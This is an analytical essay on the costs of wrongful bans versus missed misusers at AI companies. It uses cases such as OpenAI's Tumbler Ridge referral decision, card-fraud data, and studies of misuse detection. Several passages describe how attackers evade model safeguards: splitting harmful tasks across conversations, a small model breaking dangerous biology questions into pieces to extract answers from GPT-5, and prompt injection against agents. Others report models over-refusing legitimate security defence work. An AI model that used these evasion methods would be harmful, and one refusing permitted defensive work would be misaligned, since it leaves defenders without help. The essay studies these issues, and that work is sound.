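Suppose a missed misuser costs $1,000 and a company is deciding about three accounts. The first belongs to someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes and could switch to a competitor the same day. The second belongs to a freelance programmer who earns $2,000 a week and would get 15% less done in a week without the tool. The third belongs to another freelancer, who would also miss a deadline and lose a client worth $10,000.

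| User | Cost of a wrongful ban (*F*) | Ban when the probability of misuse exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe user | $20 | 2% |
| Freelancer, slow week | $300 | 23% |
| Freelancer who loses a client | $10,300 | 91% |

The company usually can't tell these people apart. If 95% of wrongly banned users are like the first, 4% like the second and 1% like the third, the average loss is $134, and the third group bears more than three-quarters of the total loss. A company that asked a few typical users what they had lost would badly underestimate *F*.

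### Lost access, data and income

On Friday 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. On its status page, it attributed the suspensions to "an issue" without giving the cause or the number of users affected. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), an independent copy of the timeline, lists Codex and logins among the affected services. The incident began at 13:26 UTC. OpenAI declared it resolved at 16:09, reopened it three hours later, and was still finding more affected users at 21:19. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after the start.

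Many users probably lost an afternoon. But the suspensions also disrupted subscriptions and credits, which took longer to repair than the logins. A mistaken suspension can continue to cause problems for the user and the company after the user regains access.

Losing stored work is worse. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* collects user reports, which it calls unverified, of closures on 7 November 2026. Most users said they received no email beforehand. One developer described losing years of chats and saved memories. Another user said OpenAI had deactivated a Pro account they had used for five years. ChatGPT was not yet four years old, so either the account began as a developer account or the report is wrong. Some closures may have been correct, since the reports include shared team accounts and OpenAI bans some kinds of sharing. If a shared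 account is closed over one person's conduct, everyone else on it loses access too.

Meta's account closures show how much users can lose when nobody corrects a mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram, with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta accused them of fraud and deception and flagged their accounts for deletion. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta replied that it would delete everything permanently and would not review the decision again.

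Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. An accusation like that can hurt someone more than losing the account, and restoring the account doesn't undo that harm.

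More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts a newspaper asked about. Even if those figures are right, they don't measure how much harm each mistake does, and a company that makes 13% fewer mistakes can still do more harm if each one becomes harder to reverse.

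Most AI users would lose less than the Hansons did. An Instagram business's audience is on Instagram, but a programmer banned from Claude keeps their clients and can usually buy a similar tool elsewhere. A business that has built its product on an AI company's API is closer to the Hansons' case, because a ban can stop the product working for all its customers.

### How much a programmer loses without the tool

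A regulator's order in 2023 made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, and two studies used the interruption to estimate what programmers lose without the tool. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the productivity of novice developers in Italy fell by 15.2%, the figure used for the freelancers above, but found no significant change among more experienced developers. It also reports that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned, though the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

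*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied the same ban with data on more than 36,000 developers in Italy and other European countries, and found almost the opposite. Less experienced users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced users did less of their routine work. Its explanation is that ChatGPT can produce faulty code on complex tasks, and beginners struggle to spot the faults. Because the two studies disagree even about whom the ban hurt, 15% is only a rough guess.

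Other evidence doesn't narrow the range much. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished a task 55.8% faster than those without it. It also cites a study in which call-centre workers were still faster during outages of their AI assistant than before they first used it, apparently because they had learned from it.

A ban on one programmer also differs from a countrywide ban like Italy's. The programmer can switch to another provider, which makes the loss smaller. But their competitors still have the tool, whereas everyone in Italy lost it together. In 2023 programmers mostly asked ChatGPT questions, and someone who now hands whole tasks to Codex or Claude Code probably has more to lose.

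### One account for everything

When several services share an account, a wrongful flag on any one of them can cut the user off from all of them. Suppose someone uses five services worth 100 each, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of wrongly flagging them. With separate accounts, the expected loss is 5 × 0.001 × 100, or 0.5 a year. If any flag closes all five, the user faces the same number of mistakes but loses five times as much from each, so the expected loss is 5 × 0.001 × 500, or 2.5 a year.

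This is why Google's suspension of a developer in November 2026 alarmed so many people, even though the account was a secondary one and Google reversed the suspension within a day. Most people have only the appeal form, but Sharma notes that this developer had a viral post and direct contact with someone at Google DeepMind.

A second developer, Ed Andersen, said that an attempt to buy fried chicken by phone led Google to freeze the payments account. Andersen said the freeze stopped income from AdSense, Google's advertising service, and that Google also removed a YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. This is one user's report. Andersen did not claim to have lost the whole Google account, but that detail was dropped as the post spread.

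Google changed Antigravity's terms within days. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the old terms put users' "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" at risk, which left some developers unsure how far a penalty could reach. Under the new terms, users who commit violations may lose access to Antigravity, but they can appeal, and there will be "no impact on your broader Google account". This promise applies only to Antigravity, and Google's rules for Gemini still allow broader penalties.

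Disabling a single service would not have helped the suspended developer. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as blaming "automated account security signals". Those signals are meant to detect stolen accounts, and if a thief has taken over an account, locking only the coding app would leave the email and photos exposed. Disabling one service makes sense as a penalty for misuse, but when Google suspects theft, the user mainly needs a quick way to prove the account is theirs. Google said it would let more people do this by text message.

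Some developers said they would keep Gemini away from their main accounts or open throwaway ones to try it. That limits what they can lose, but it also makes them look more like fraudsters, who use new accounts with no history. Precautions taken for fear of false positives could therefore lead to more honest users being wrongly flagged.

### Security work that doesn't get done

When a model refuses to help an honest user who is a defender, other people may also be harmed. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested language models on 2,390 examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect computer networks from attackers. The models refused defensive requests containing security-related words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems (closing weak points before anyone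 exploits them) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware.

Telling the models that the user had permission made them refuse more often. The study suggests that the models treated the justification as a sign of an attack. An honest tester who tries to clear up a misunderstanding may therefore make it worse, at least when only a model reads the explanation.

These were single refusals by the models, not bans, and a defender can often reword the request or find the answer elsewhere. The study doesn't include an estimate of how many systems stayed vulnerable as a result. Still, even rare harm of this kind could matter. If one wrongful ban in 100 leaves open a vulnerability that an attacker uses to do 10,000 of damage, that adds 100 to the average *F* for defenders, doubling the figure used in the earlier examples. Damage from attacks would then count against wrongful bans as well as missed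 attackers.

### What refused payments cost

A false decline is an honest payment that a bank or shop refuses because it suspects fraud. Javelin's *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015) estimated that 15% of US cardholders had at least one in the previous year, and that the refused payments totalled almost $118 billion. By comparison, the Federal Reserve (2018) estimated fraud in all US noncash payments, including cheques and bank transfers, at $8.3 billion in 2015.

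The $118 billion overstates the loss from false alarms, so they didn't necessarily cost 14 times as much as fraud. It is the full value of the refused payments, but the customer keeps the money, the shop keeps the goods, and the payment often goes through on a second attempt. If half the sales went through in the end and shops would have made a 20% profit on the rest, the shops' loss would be about $12 billion. The Federal Reserve's figure covers only the fraud that got past the checks. It leaves out the fraud that the refusals stopped, so even a fair comparison of the two amounts couldn't show that banks refuse too many payments.

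Some of the lost sales go to other shops. Oxford Economics' *Black Boxes and Paradoxes* (2020), written with the payment company Checkout.com, put merchants' losses from false declines at $20.3 billion in 2019. Of this, $12.7 billion went to competitors and $7.6 billion was "simply lost". The merchants that refused the payments lost both amounts, but only the second is clearly a loss to the economy as a whole. An AI company that bans a paying user likewise loses the revenue, even if the user switches to a competitor the same day and suffers little.

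Checkout.com's later paper, *The Hidden Billion-Dollar Opportunity*, puts the loss at $50.7 billion across the US, UK, France and Germany in 2022. *Checkout.com research finds US businesses lag behind in payment performance* quotes Oxford Economics as saying that growth in online shopping explains only a third of the increase since 2019. Visa's *Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric* says that false positives have kept rising while fraud has fallen for two years. Companies may be refusing too many payments, or the extra refusals may have brought fraud down. Both companies sell services that promise to fix the problem, which is a reason to treat their figures as rough.

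Central banks have much better data on fraud. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) breaks down US debit card fraud by whether the bank, the merchant or the cardholder paid for it. On one type of card network, merchants' losses on remote payments rose from 5.4 cents per $100 in 2021 to 12.8 cents in 2023. These statistics don't include a figure for honest payments refused.

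### Customers who don't come back

Wrongly refusing a payment may do lasting harm to the customer relationship. In Javelin's survey, 39% of people who had experienced a false decline said they abandoned the card afterwards. Survey answers don't always match what people do, so records of card use are better evidence. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* reports figures from Fiserv, a card payment processor, showing that the number of active cards fell by 20% after two or more false declines. Monthly spending on cards with at least two declines in six months was 15% lower than on cards with none.

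Even the records don't prove that the declines caused the whole drop. Someone who makes unusual purchases on a long trip may trigger more false alarms and then spend less once they get home. Fiserv also advises banks on reducing false declines, so it may have an interest in a high estimate. A drop of 15% to 20% is plausible but could be too high. The figures also don't cover AI subscriptions, for which about the best public evidence is the programmer Steve Yegge's remark that it would be months before he considered a Google model again.

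### What happened when a bank's false alarms fell by half

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) used data from the Spanish bank BBVA to see how much a better detector could save. The data covered about 900 million card transactions over three years, roughly 1 in 7,000 of them fraudulent. BBVA's existing system assessed each transaction largely in isolation. The new one also used the card's history, such as the average amount spent, the time between purchases and the number of different shops. Software generated more than 200 such measures, and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, learned which patterns indicated fraud.

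The researchers set the new model's threshold to catch at least 89% of frauds, then tested it on 1.85 million transactions it had not seen. False alarms fell by 81%, but the bank's total cost went up.

| Result | BBVA's system | New model | New model, adjusted for amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest payments flagged | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
| Frauds missed | 4,741 | 5,247 | 4,729 |
| Cost of false alarms | €319,000 | €39,000 | €184,000 |
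| Cost of missed fraud | €125,000 | €639,000 | €72,000 |
| Total cost | €445,000 | €678,000 | €255,000 |

The new model missed only about 500 more frauds than the old one, but the frauds it missed were much larger. The researchers then multiplied each transaction's score by its amount, so that the system would flag large payments more readily. This brought back some false alarms, but there were still 54% fewer than under BBVA's system, and the bank's cost fell by about €190,000. An AI company that reported only the first version's drop in false alarms would have announced a success while the total cost was rising.

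The saving depends on whose losses count. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the refused purchases would not go through on the card, and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on those. A false alarm therefore costs the bank 0.875% of the payment, or about €1.10 on average under the old system, while a missed fraud costs it the full amount. Under the formula, the bank should then refuse any payment with more than a 0.9% chance of fraud. If the bank also counted the shops' lost profit, at 20% of each lost sale, the threshold would rise to about 10%. BBVA's system flagged honest payments worth roughly €36 million in total, but in the bank's calculation they cost only €319,000.

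The test was also limited to old data from cards that had suffered fraud at some point. About 1 in 43 of those transactions was fraudulent, so precision in ordinary traffic could be much lower than in the test. The researchers listed measuring the effect on customers' loyalty as a next step.

They also left out the time that staff spend on alerts. *Managing Fraud in Remote Payments* (Markiewicz and Sullivan, 2017) reports that manually reviewing a risky online payment takes 5 to 15 minutes on average. At that pace, checking 289,124 false alarms would take between 24,000 and 72,000 hours. The improved model would save at least 13,000 of those hours, worth €260,000 at €20 an hour, which is more than the saving in the study. Banks don't investigate every alert so thoroughly, but false alarms take up staff time even when no customer complains. At the same pace, reviewing Anthropic's 398,000 appeals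 from the first half of 2026 would take 33,000 to 100,000 hours.

### Closed bank accounts

Losing a bank account can do more harm than having a payment refused, because the customer may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. Banks have to look for signs of money laundering and report them to the authorities, and regulators punish them heavily for failing to do so. In 2024 the Canadian bank TD pleaded guilty to US charges over such failures and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A bank that reports or drops an honest customer faces no comparable penalty. US law also forbids it to tell the customer that it has filed a report.

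Suppose a customer brings the bank $100 in profit, and missing a money launderer would cost it $100,000 in expected penalties. The bank gains by closing the account once the chance of laundering is above 0.1%. If losing the account would cost an honest customer another $5,000, and the bank had to count that loss, the threshold would be almost 5%. Alerts also give the bank a reason to close accounts. If each one costs $50 to investigate, a customer who triggers three a year is unprofitable even if every investigation clears them.

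Larger penalties for missing criminals encourage banks to report weaker suspicions. Investigators then have to find the useful reports among many more useless ones, so they don't necessarily catch more criminals.

### Whether AI companies face the same incentive

AI companies also bear only part of the harm from a wrongful ban. When OpenAI wrongly bans someone on its $200-a-month Pro plan, it loses that revenue, while the user may lose a client worth fifty times as much. If the user is on the free plan, the company loses almost nothing. Wrongly banning a large business customer would be expensive, so a company that considers only its own losses will be too quick to ban individuals and too slow to ban big customers.

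AI companies face less regular pressure to catch misusers than banks do. They don't generally pay a set penalty for each one they miss, but a miss can lead to much worse. When the US government learned of a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic ended up suspending the model for everyone. An episode like that gives a company good reason to err on the side of blocking.

AI companies have more reason than banks to be careful, because their customers can switch quickly and no general rule stops the companies from explaining a ban. But competition mainly protects users whose bans will get publicity. Google's developer had an audience of millions, and the New York Times covered Rodney's case. In a company's data, an ordinary user who leaves quietly after a wrongful ban looks much like an attacker who gave up.

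### Measuring the cost for AI accounts

If the fault behind OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June hit accounts more or less at random, the company could use it to estimate how many customers a short wrongful suspension drives away. It could compare how many of the suspended users and how many similar users it left alone still subscribed six months later. This comparison would avoid the problem that affects Fiserv's figures.

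That would measure the company's loss. To measure users' losses, the company would have to survey the people it wrongly banned, including those who never appealed, and request invoices or other evidence for large claims. The sample would need to be large because a few people probably bear most of the losses. If 1 wrongly banned user in 100 loses a client, a survey of 200 has a 13% chance of missing all such cases, while a survey of 5,000 would find about 50.

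Companies already have some of the other facts they need, such as how long each mistaken ban lasted, whether the user got their data back and how many people shared the account. They could start by publishing how long each ban lasted, since a one-hour ban and a six-month ban count equally in today's overturn figures. The harm from unfinished security work is harder to measure. Researchers could give two groups of defenders the same vulnerable systems, block one group's requests as often as a real classifier would, and count the vulnerabilities each group leaves unfixed.

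## What it costs to miss an attacker, and how much a ban prevents

The ban threshold also depends on *M*, the harm that banning a misuser would prevent. Even a correct ban may prevent very little. In 2025 OpenAI found, reviewed and banned the account of someone who, eight months later, carried out a mass shooting in Canada in which eight people died.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who was describing scenarios involving gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that staff then reviewed the account to decide whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but did not report it because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of employees debated contacting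 the police before company leaders decided against it.

On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and finally herself. Once her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company has a system for spotting banned users who return, including people banned over violence, but the system had not caught her.

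Detection worked the first time. The classifier flagged one account out of hundreds of millions and reviewers banned it, so a lower threshold for flags would have added nothing at that point. The response was incomplete, because the user was free to open another account and nobody who could have checked on her was told.

A ban prevents most when the attacker needs the model. Someone who can't write malware without Claude can no longer write it once banned. A shooter mainly needs a gun, so the account matters more as a warning sign, and closing it can leave the company knowing less about a dangerous person. British Columbia alleges that one shooter used ChatGPT to plan her attack and continued on a new account after she was banned. The ban could still have helped if it had kept her out.

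### The new criteria and the lawsuits

OpenAI now says it would report the same account to the police. According to O'Leary, the company made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when violence is imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases.

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that this work with experts had begun "several months ago", so it probably started before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in force before the shooting, staff who reviewed old bans for violence might have reported the June case to the police in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. Re-examining old cases whenever the criteria change would take little work compared with building a better classifier, since staff have already read the accounts.

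*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) counted 41 lawsuits by November from victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. The province alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Plaintiffs in other suits blame the company's global affairs team (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies those claims.

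The two sides also disagree about the law. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California has a duty to protect people threatened by a patient. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn the police. It also argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, as it does books and video games.

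On 5 December a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations may show how much of the planning involved ChatGPT, and so how much a ban that kept her off it could have prevented.

If courts impose a duty to warn, AI companies will have much the same incentive to over-report that banks have with money laundering.

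### What a wrongful referral costs

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that it gave no countries, outcomes or figures for earlier quarters. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is a large increase, or how many of the people it reported were dangerous.

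OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples. One, which Rijo traces to a Kyrgyz news site citing the BBC, concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities say that his chats over a two-month period included plans to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody, then went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

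His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies might help show whether he was making a plan or writing fiction. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if he is innocent, it harmed him far more than a mistaken ban would have.

The threshold formula works for referrals too, with one addition. Let *s* be the share of the harm that police prevent after a correct referral. Reporting a user is then worthwhile when

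*p* × *s* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose an attack does $100 million of harm and police stop one in five of the attackers they hear about. A wrongful referral does $10,000 of harm on average, counting the many people who get a phone call and the few who go to jail. The company should then report anyone with more than a 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) chance of carrying out an attack.

That would mean reporting up to 2,000 innocent people for each attacker, and the police would have little time to look into any of them. If the police stopped one attacker in 100 instead of one in five, the threshold would rise to about 1%. A company that lowers its threshold therefore makes each referral less useful. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't set the threshold from hindsight about one case. OpenAI would have to say how many accounts looked as worrying as the one in June 2025 and never led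 to violence for us to know where the threshold belongs.

A wrongful referral is also harder to correct than a wrongful ban. A banned user knows about the ban and can appeal to the company, while someone under investigation may not know that a chatbot company reported them, and the company can't end the investigation. If people with violent thoughts stop describing them to ChatGPT because they fear the police, some will lose a source of help, and OpenAI will lose the warning signs it relies on.

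### Why bans leak

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can change their names for free. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Each can see the other's past behavior, but only under the name the other uses now. If everyone trusts newcomers, a cheater can take advantage of someone, pick a new name and start again.

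Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a good record. A cheat who changes names then has to go through that treatment again. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. Honest newcomers are therefore treated poorly because others can shed a bad reputation.

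An AI company faces the same choice. It can give new accounts full access, which lets a banned attacker return and lose little, or it can restrict every new account. Suppose the restrictions last ten days and cost each honest user $1 a day. If 1 new account in 10,000 belongs to a returning attacker, honest newcomers lose about $100,000 for each attacker the company delays.

Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers but keeps out some who can't afford it. Another option was a free pseudonym that each person can get only once, which requires someone to check identities.

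A ban interrupts an attacker's work even if the attacker can return with another account. Suppose someone does harm at a steady rate for *T* days before each ban and needs *d* days to get another account working. Repeated bans then prevent *d* / (*T* + *d*) of the harm they would otherwise do.

| Days of misuse before each ban | Days needed to return | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 3% |
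| 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 10 | 77% |

Catching attackers ten times faster helps as much as making them take ten times longer to return, and it doesn't burden honest newcomers unless the company does it by flagging more of them. The formula doesn't cover an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer.

### Harm before and after a ban

AI companies publish reports on attackers they have caught, some of whom had already done serious damage. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation.

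Other campaigns achieved much less. The Russian influence operation that OpenAI described in August 2026 had an elaborate disguise but appears to have reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI banned the operators from ChatGPT, which they had used to promote their organisation, but couldn't take down their website. Public exposure may have hurt the operation more than losing the accounts did.

Some evidence suggests that attackers return after a ban. In October 2024, OpenAI first reported banning accounts from Stop News, a Russian influence operation, and a year later it was banning the operation's accounts again. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) cites recent threat reports in which attackers used several accounts, sessions or models to refine harmful material.

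These reports can't provide an average for *M*, because companies choose which cases to publish and can't write about attackers they never noticed. A report usually ends with the ban, so readers rarely learn whether the person stopped, came back or went to another provider. If OpenAI had published the June 2025 case as a success that autumn, readers wouldn't have known about the second account.

### The switch to downloadable models

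A banned attacker can also use a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can flag or ban them. In November 2025, Google reported that APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, had used malware that got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model anyone can download. A ban by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic would not have affected that malware.

How much a ban prevents depends on how much worse the attacker does after switching to another model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference misuse uplift. It is an attacker's success rate with a strong, guarded model minus the success rate with a weak model that has no safeguards.

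The test used 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. A small downloadable model then split each question into harmless-looking parts, put those to GPT-5 and combined the answers, which raised the score to about 51%. On its own, the small model did little better than guessing, so access to GPT-5 made a large difference.

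But Brown and colleagues kept only questions that weak models got wrong, about 1% of those they generated. Their result shows that a strong model can help with the hardest questions, but it doesn't show that the model helps with most misuse. Their small model also dates from 2024. Downloadable models have improved greatly since then, and as they catch up with commercial models, banning someone from a commercial model prevents less misuse.

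Suppose an attacker would do 1,000 units of harm with the best commercial model and 600 with a downloadable one. If half of banned attackers get back in and the rest switch to the downloadable model, the average harm after a ban is 800 units, so the ban prevents 200. If a wrongful ban does 100 units of harm, the company should ban a user only when it is more than 33% sure the user is an attacker, compared with 9% if bans stopped attackers completely.

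A company should also consider what it loses when it closes an attacker's account. While the account is open, investigators can study the attacker's methods and warn the victims. This is a reason to investigate quickly before closing the account, but a weak reason to leave it open for long.

### Misuse spread over many conversations

Some attackers never trigger a ban because none of their requests looks dangerous enough. Brown and colleagues give the example of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, leaving one person dead and seven injured. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. Many people ask about those things for innocent reasons, and much of the information is easy to find elsewhere.

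Isak and Dressman tested whether splitting up a harmful task makes models more likely to help. They gave nine models two tasks, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary weapon, and counted an attempt as a success if it produced at least half of what an attacker would need. The success rate was 18.7% when they asked for everything at once, 26% when they spread the requests over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used a separate conversation for each part. Splitting the task made little difference for two of the models.

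A detector can counter this by looking at everything a user has done. Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, ignores the reasons a user gives and records what the model produced. Experts list the components of each kind of attack. Magnet checks every session against the lists, adds any components it finds to the user's total, and flags the user once the total is high enough. Harmless sessions don't reduce the total.

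They compared it on 336 scenarios with a detector that judged each session separately and one that picked out a user's 20 most suspicious messages. Isak and Dressman report precision but not false positive rates. Their figures are consistent with an even split between attacks and other cases, and assuming that split gives the following counts.

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 168 | Other cases flagged, out of 168 |
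|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 (1.8%) |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 (3.6%) |

Looking across sessions caught far more attacks and roughly doubled the false positives. About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct in this test, where half the cases were attacks. If only 1 user in 10,000 were an attacker, about 1 flag in 480 would be correct at the same error rates. Six false positives are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely.

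Brown and colleagues found a similar benefit from tracking users. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard safety classifier that processed one request at a time scored 0.60 on attacks split across requests, and training it on examples of such attacks raised this to 0.76. A larger model that was given up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests scored 0.86. But when attackers mixed in many harmless requests, false positives rose significantly for every detector. A company that insists on catching these attackers will wrongly flag more heavy users, because their long histories are likely to contain a few suspicious-looking requests.

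### Catching misuse in time

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether monitors detect misuse at the right moment. They generated about 6,200 conversations in which an AI agent uses tools such as email. In some, the user splits a harmful task into parts. In others, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection).

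Each monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action caught 94% of the split-up tasks and more than 99% of the injections. One that judged the intent behind the whole conversation did about as well on split-up tasks, but couldn't detect injections without flagging at least 63% of harmless conversations. The user is innocent in an injection, so a company that banned users based on a conversation's content could punish the victim.

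The monitors' timing was much worse. On split-up tasks, monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag during the harmful stage in only 33% to 50% of cases. Most of the rest came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Early flags give a company more time to act, but the evidence is weaker, which makes them a poor basis for a permanent ban.

A 10% false positive rate would also be far too high for ordinary traffic, where misuse is rare. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the monitors are ready to block real users.

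### When the model has already refused

Pramod and colleagues also made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused before doing any harm. Most of the action-based monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. One monitor rated the refusals as highly suspicious, apparently because the agent described the harm it was declining to cause.

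Whether this is a mistake depends on what the monitor is for. If it is meant to stop harmful actions, an interruption achieves nothing because the refusal has already stopped them. But a refused request for help with an attack is still evidence about the user, so a company trying to find dangerous people could miss someone planning violence if it discarded every conversation that ended in a refusal. Magnet's test has a similar problem, because its non-attack cases include failed attacks.

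The monitor should judge what the user asked for, though, and ignore whether the model refused. Models often refuse legitimate security work, as the test with material from a student cyber defence competition showed. If the monitor counts a refusal as evidence, the model's mistake can make an honest defender look suspicious, and a reviewer may think two systems independently found a problem.

### A new account has no history

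Tracking users across conversations works only if the company knows the conversations belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman assume attackers stick to one user ID, and Brown and colleagues assume the company can trace all of a person's queries. Both acknowledge that attackers may spread their activity over several accounts. A new account starts with an empty record, so when a banned user opens one, a detector like Magnet can lose the history it needs.

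Isak and Dressman suggest looking for links that are harder to change, such as payment methods and devices. These could help a company recognise a banned user who opens a new account and carry their history over to it. But if a family shares a computer or a small firm pays with one card, a wrongful ban on one person could lead the company to ban the others. It is therefore better to treat a link as a reason to look at an account more closely than to ban it automatically.

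### Tracking what happens after bans

AI companies could measure how often banned users return. A company with poor detection would undercount these returns, but it could correct for this by banning testers, asking them to come back, and measuring how many it catches. If it finds 200 returns per 1,000 bans and catches 40% of the testers, the true figure is probably nearer 500. For this estimate to hold, the testers would have to try about as hard as real attackers do.

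Measuring how much harm bans prevent requires a comparison with similar users who kept their accounts. Leaving dangerous accounts open for an experiment would be reckless, but a company could compare users who scored just above the ban threshold with users just below it. Suppose investigators later find misuse by 10% of the people just below the threshold and 7% of those just above it, including through any new accounts they opened. Bans would then have prevented about 30% of the misuse that investigators could observe. The overall reduction may be smaller, because some banned people will have moved to other providers or downloadable models. Companies could detect some moves between providers by sharing information about banned users, but an honest user banned by mistake could then lose access to several services.

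OpenAI could also publish what happened after its police referrals, including how many led to charges and how many people the police cleared. Its first safety report, due in early 2027, would be an obvious place for this. It should also follow up the cases that staff considered reporting but didn't. The decision not to call the police about the June 2025 account would look different if only one in 1,000 users with equally worrying accounts had gone on to attack someone than if one in ten had.

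## Whether warnings, limits and temporary suspensions work better than bans

A permanent ban hurts an honest user, or a careless one who would have stopped after a warning, far more than a short suspension does, but it does little more to an attacker who can open a new account within a day. The case for milder sanctions therefore depends on how many people, and which ones, change their behaviour in response. The best evidence comes from social media and other online communities, where the offence is usually an abusive comment or a breach of the community's own rules.

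### After Facebook deletes a comment

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if it scored above one threshold, and deleted it and warned the commenter if it scored above a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so comparing the people who posted them approximates a randomised experiment, and the results can be read as causal.

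Over the next week, first-time offenders whose comments Facebook deleted had an average of 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than users just below the deletion threshold, who averaged 0.23. Deletion with a warning therefore roughly halved later violations. Part of the drop came from commenting less. These users posted an average of 4.6 fewer comments than those just below the threshold, who posted about 13, so violations per comment fell by only about a quarter. By 28 days, the study found no significant difference in how much people posted, but the drop in violations had lasted.

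Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author. One likely reason is that people can't learn from a sanction they don't notice. But deletion and the warning always came together, so the study doesn't show which of them changed behaviour.

Repeat offenders, who also received a 24-hour suspension, had 0.28 fewer violations over 28 days, compared with 0.19 fewer for first-time offenders. The margins of error overlap widely and the two groups differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish whether the suspension had any additional effect.

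The study also counts only violations that Facebook acted on. Someone who learned to word a threat to get past the classifier would look reformed. That may not matter much for people who lose their temper in a comment thread, but it would matter a great deal for someone trying to get an AI model to write malware.

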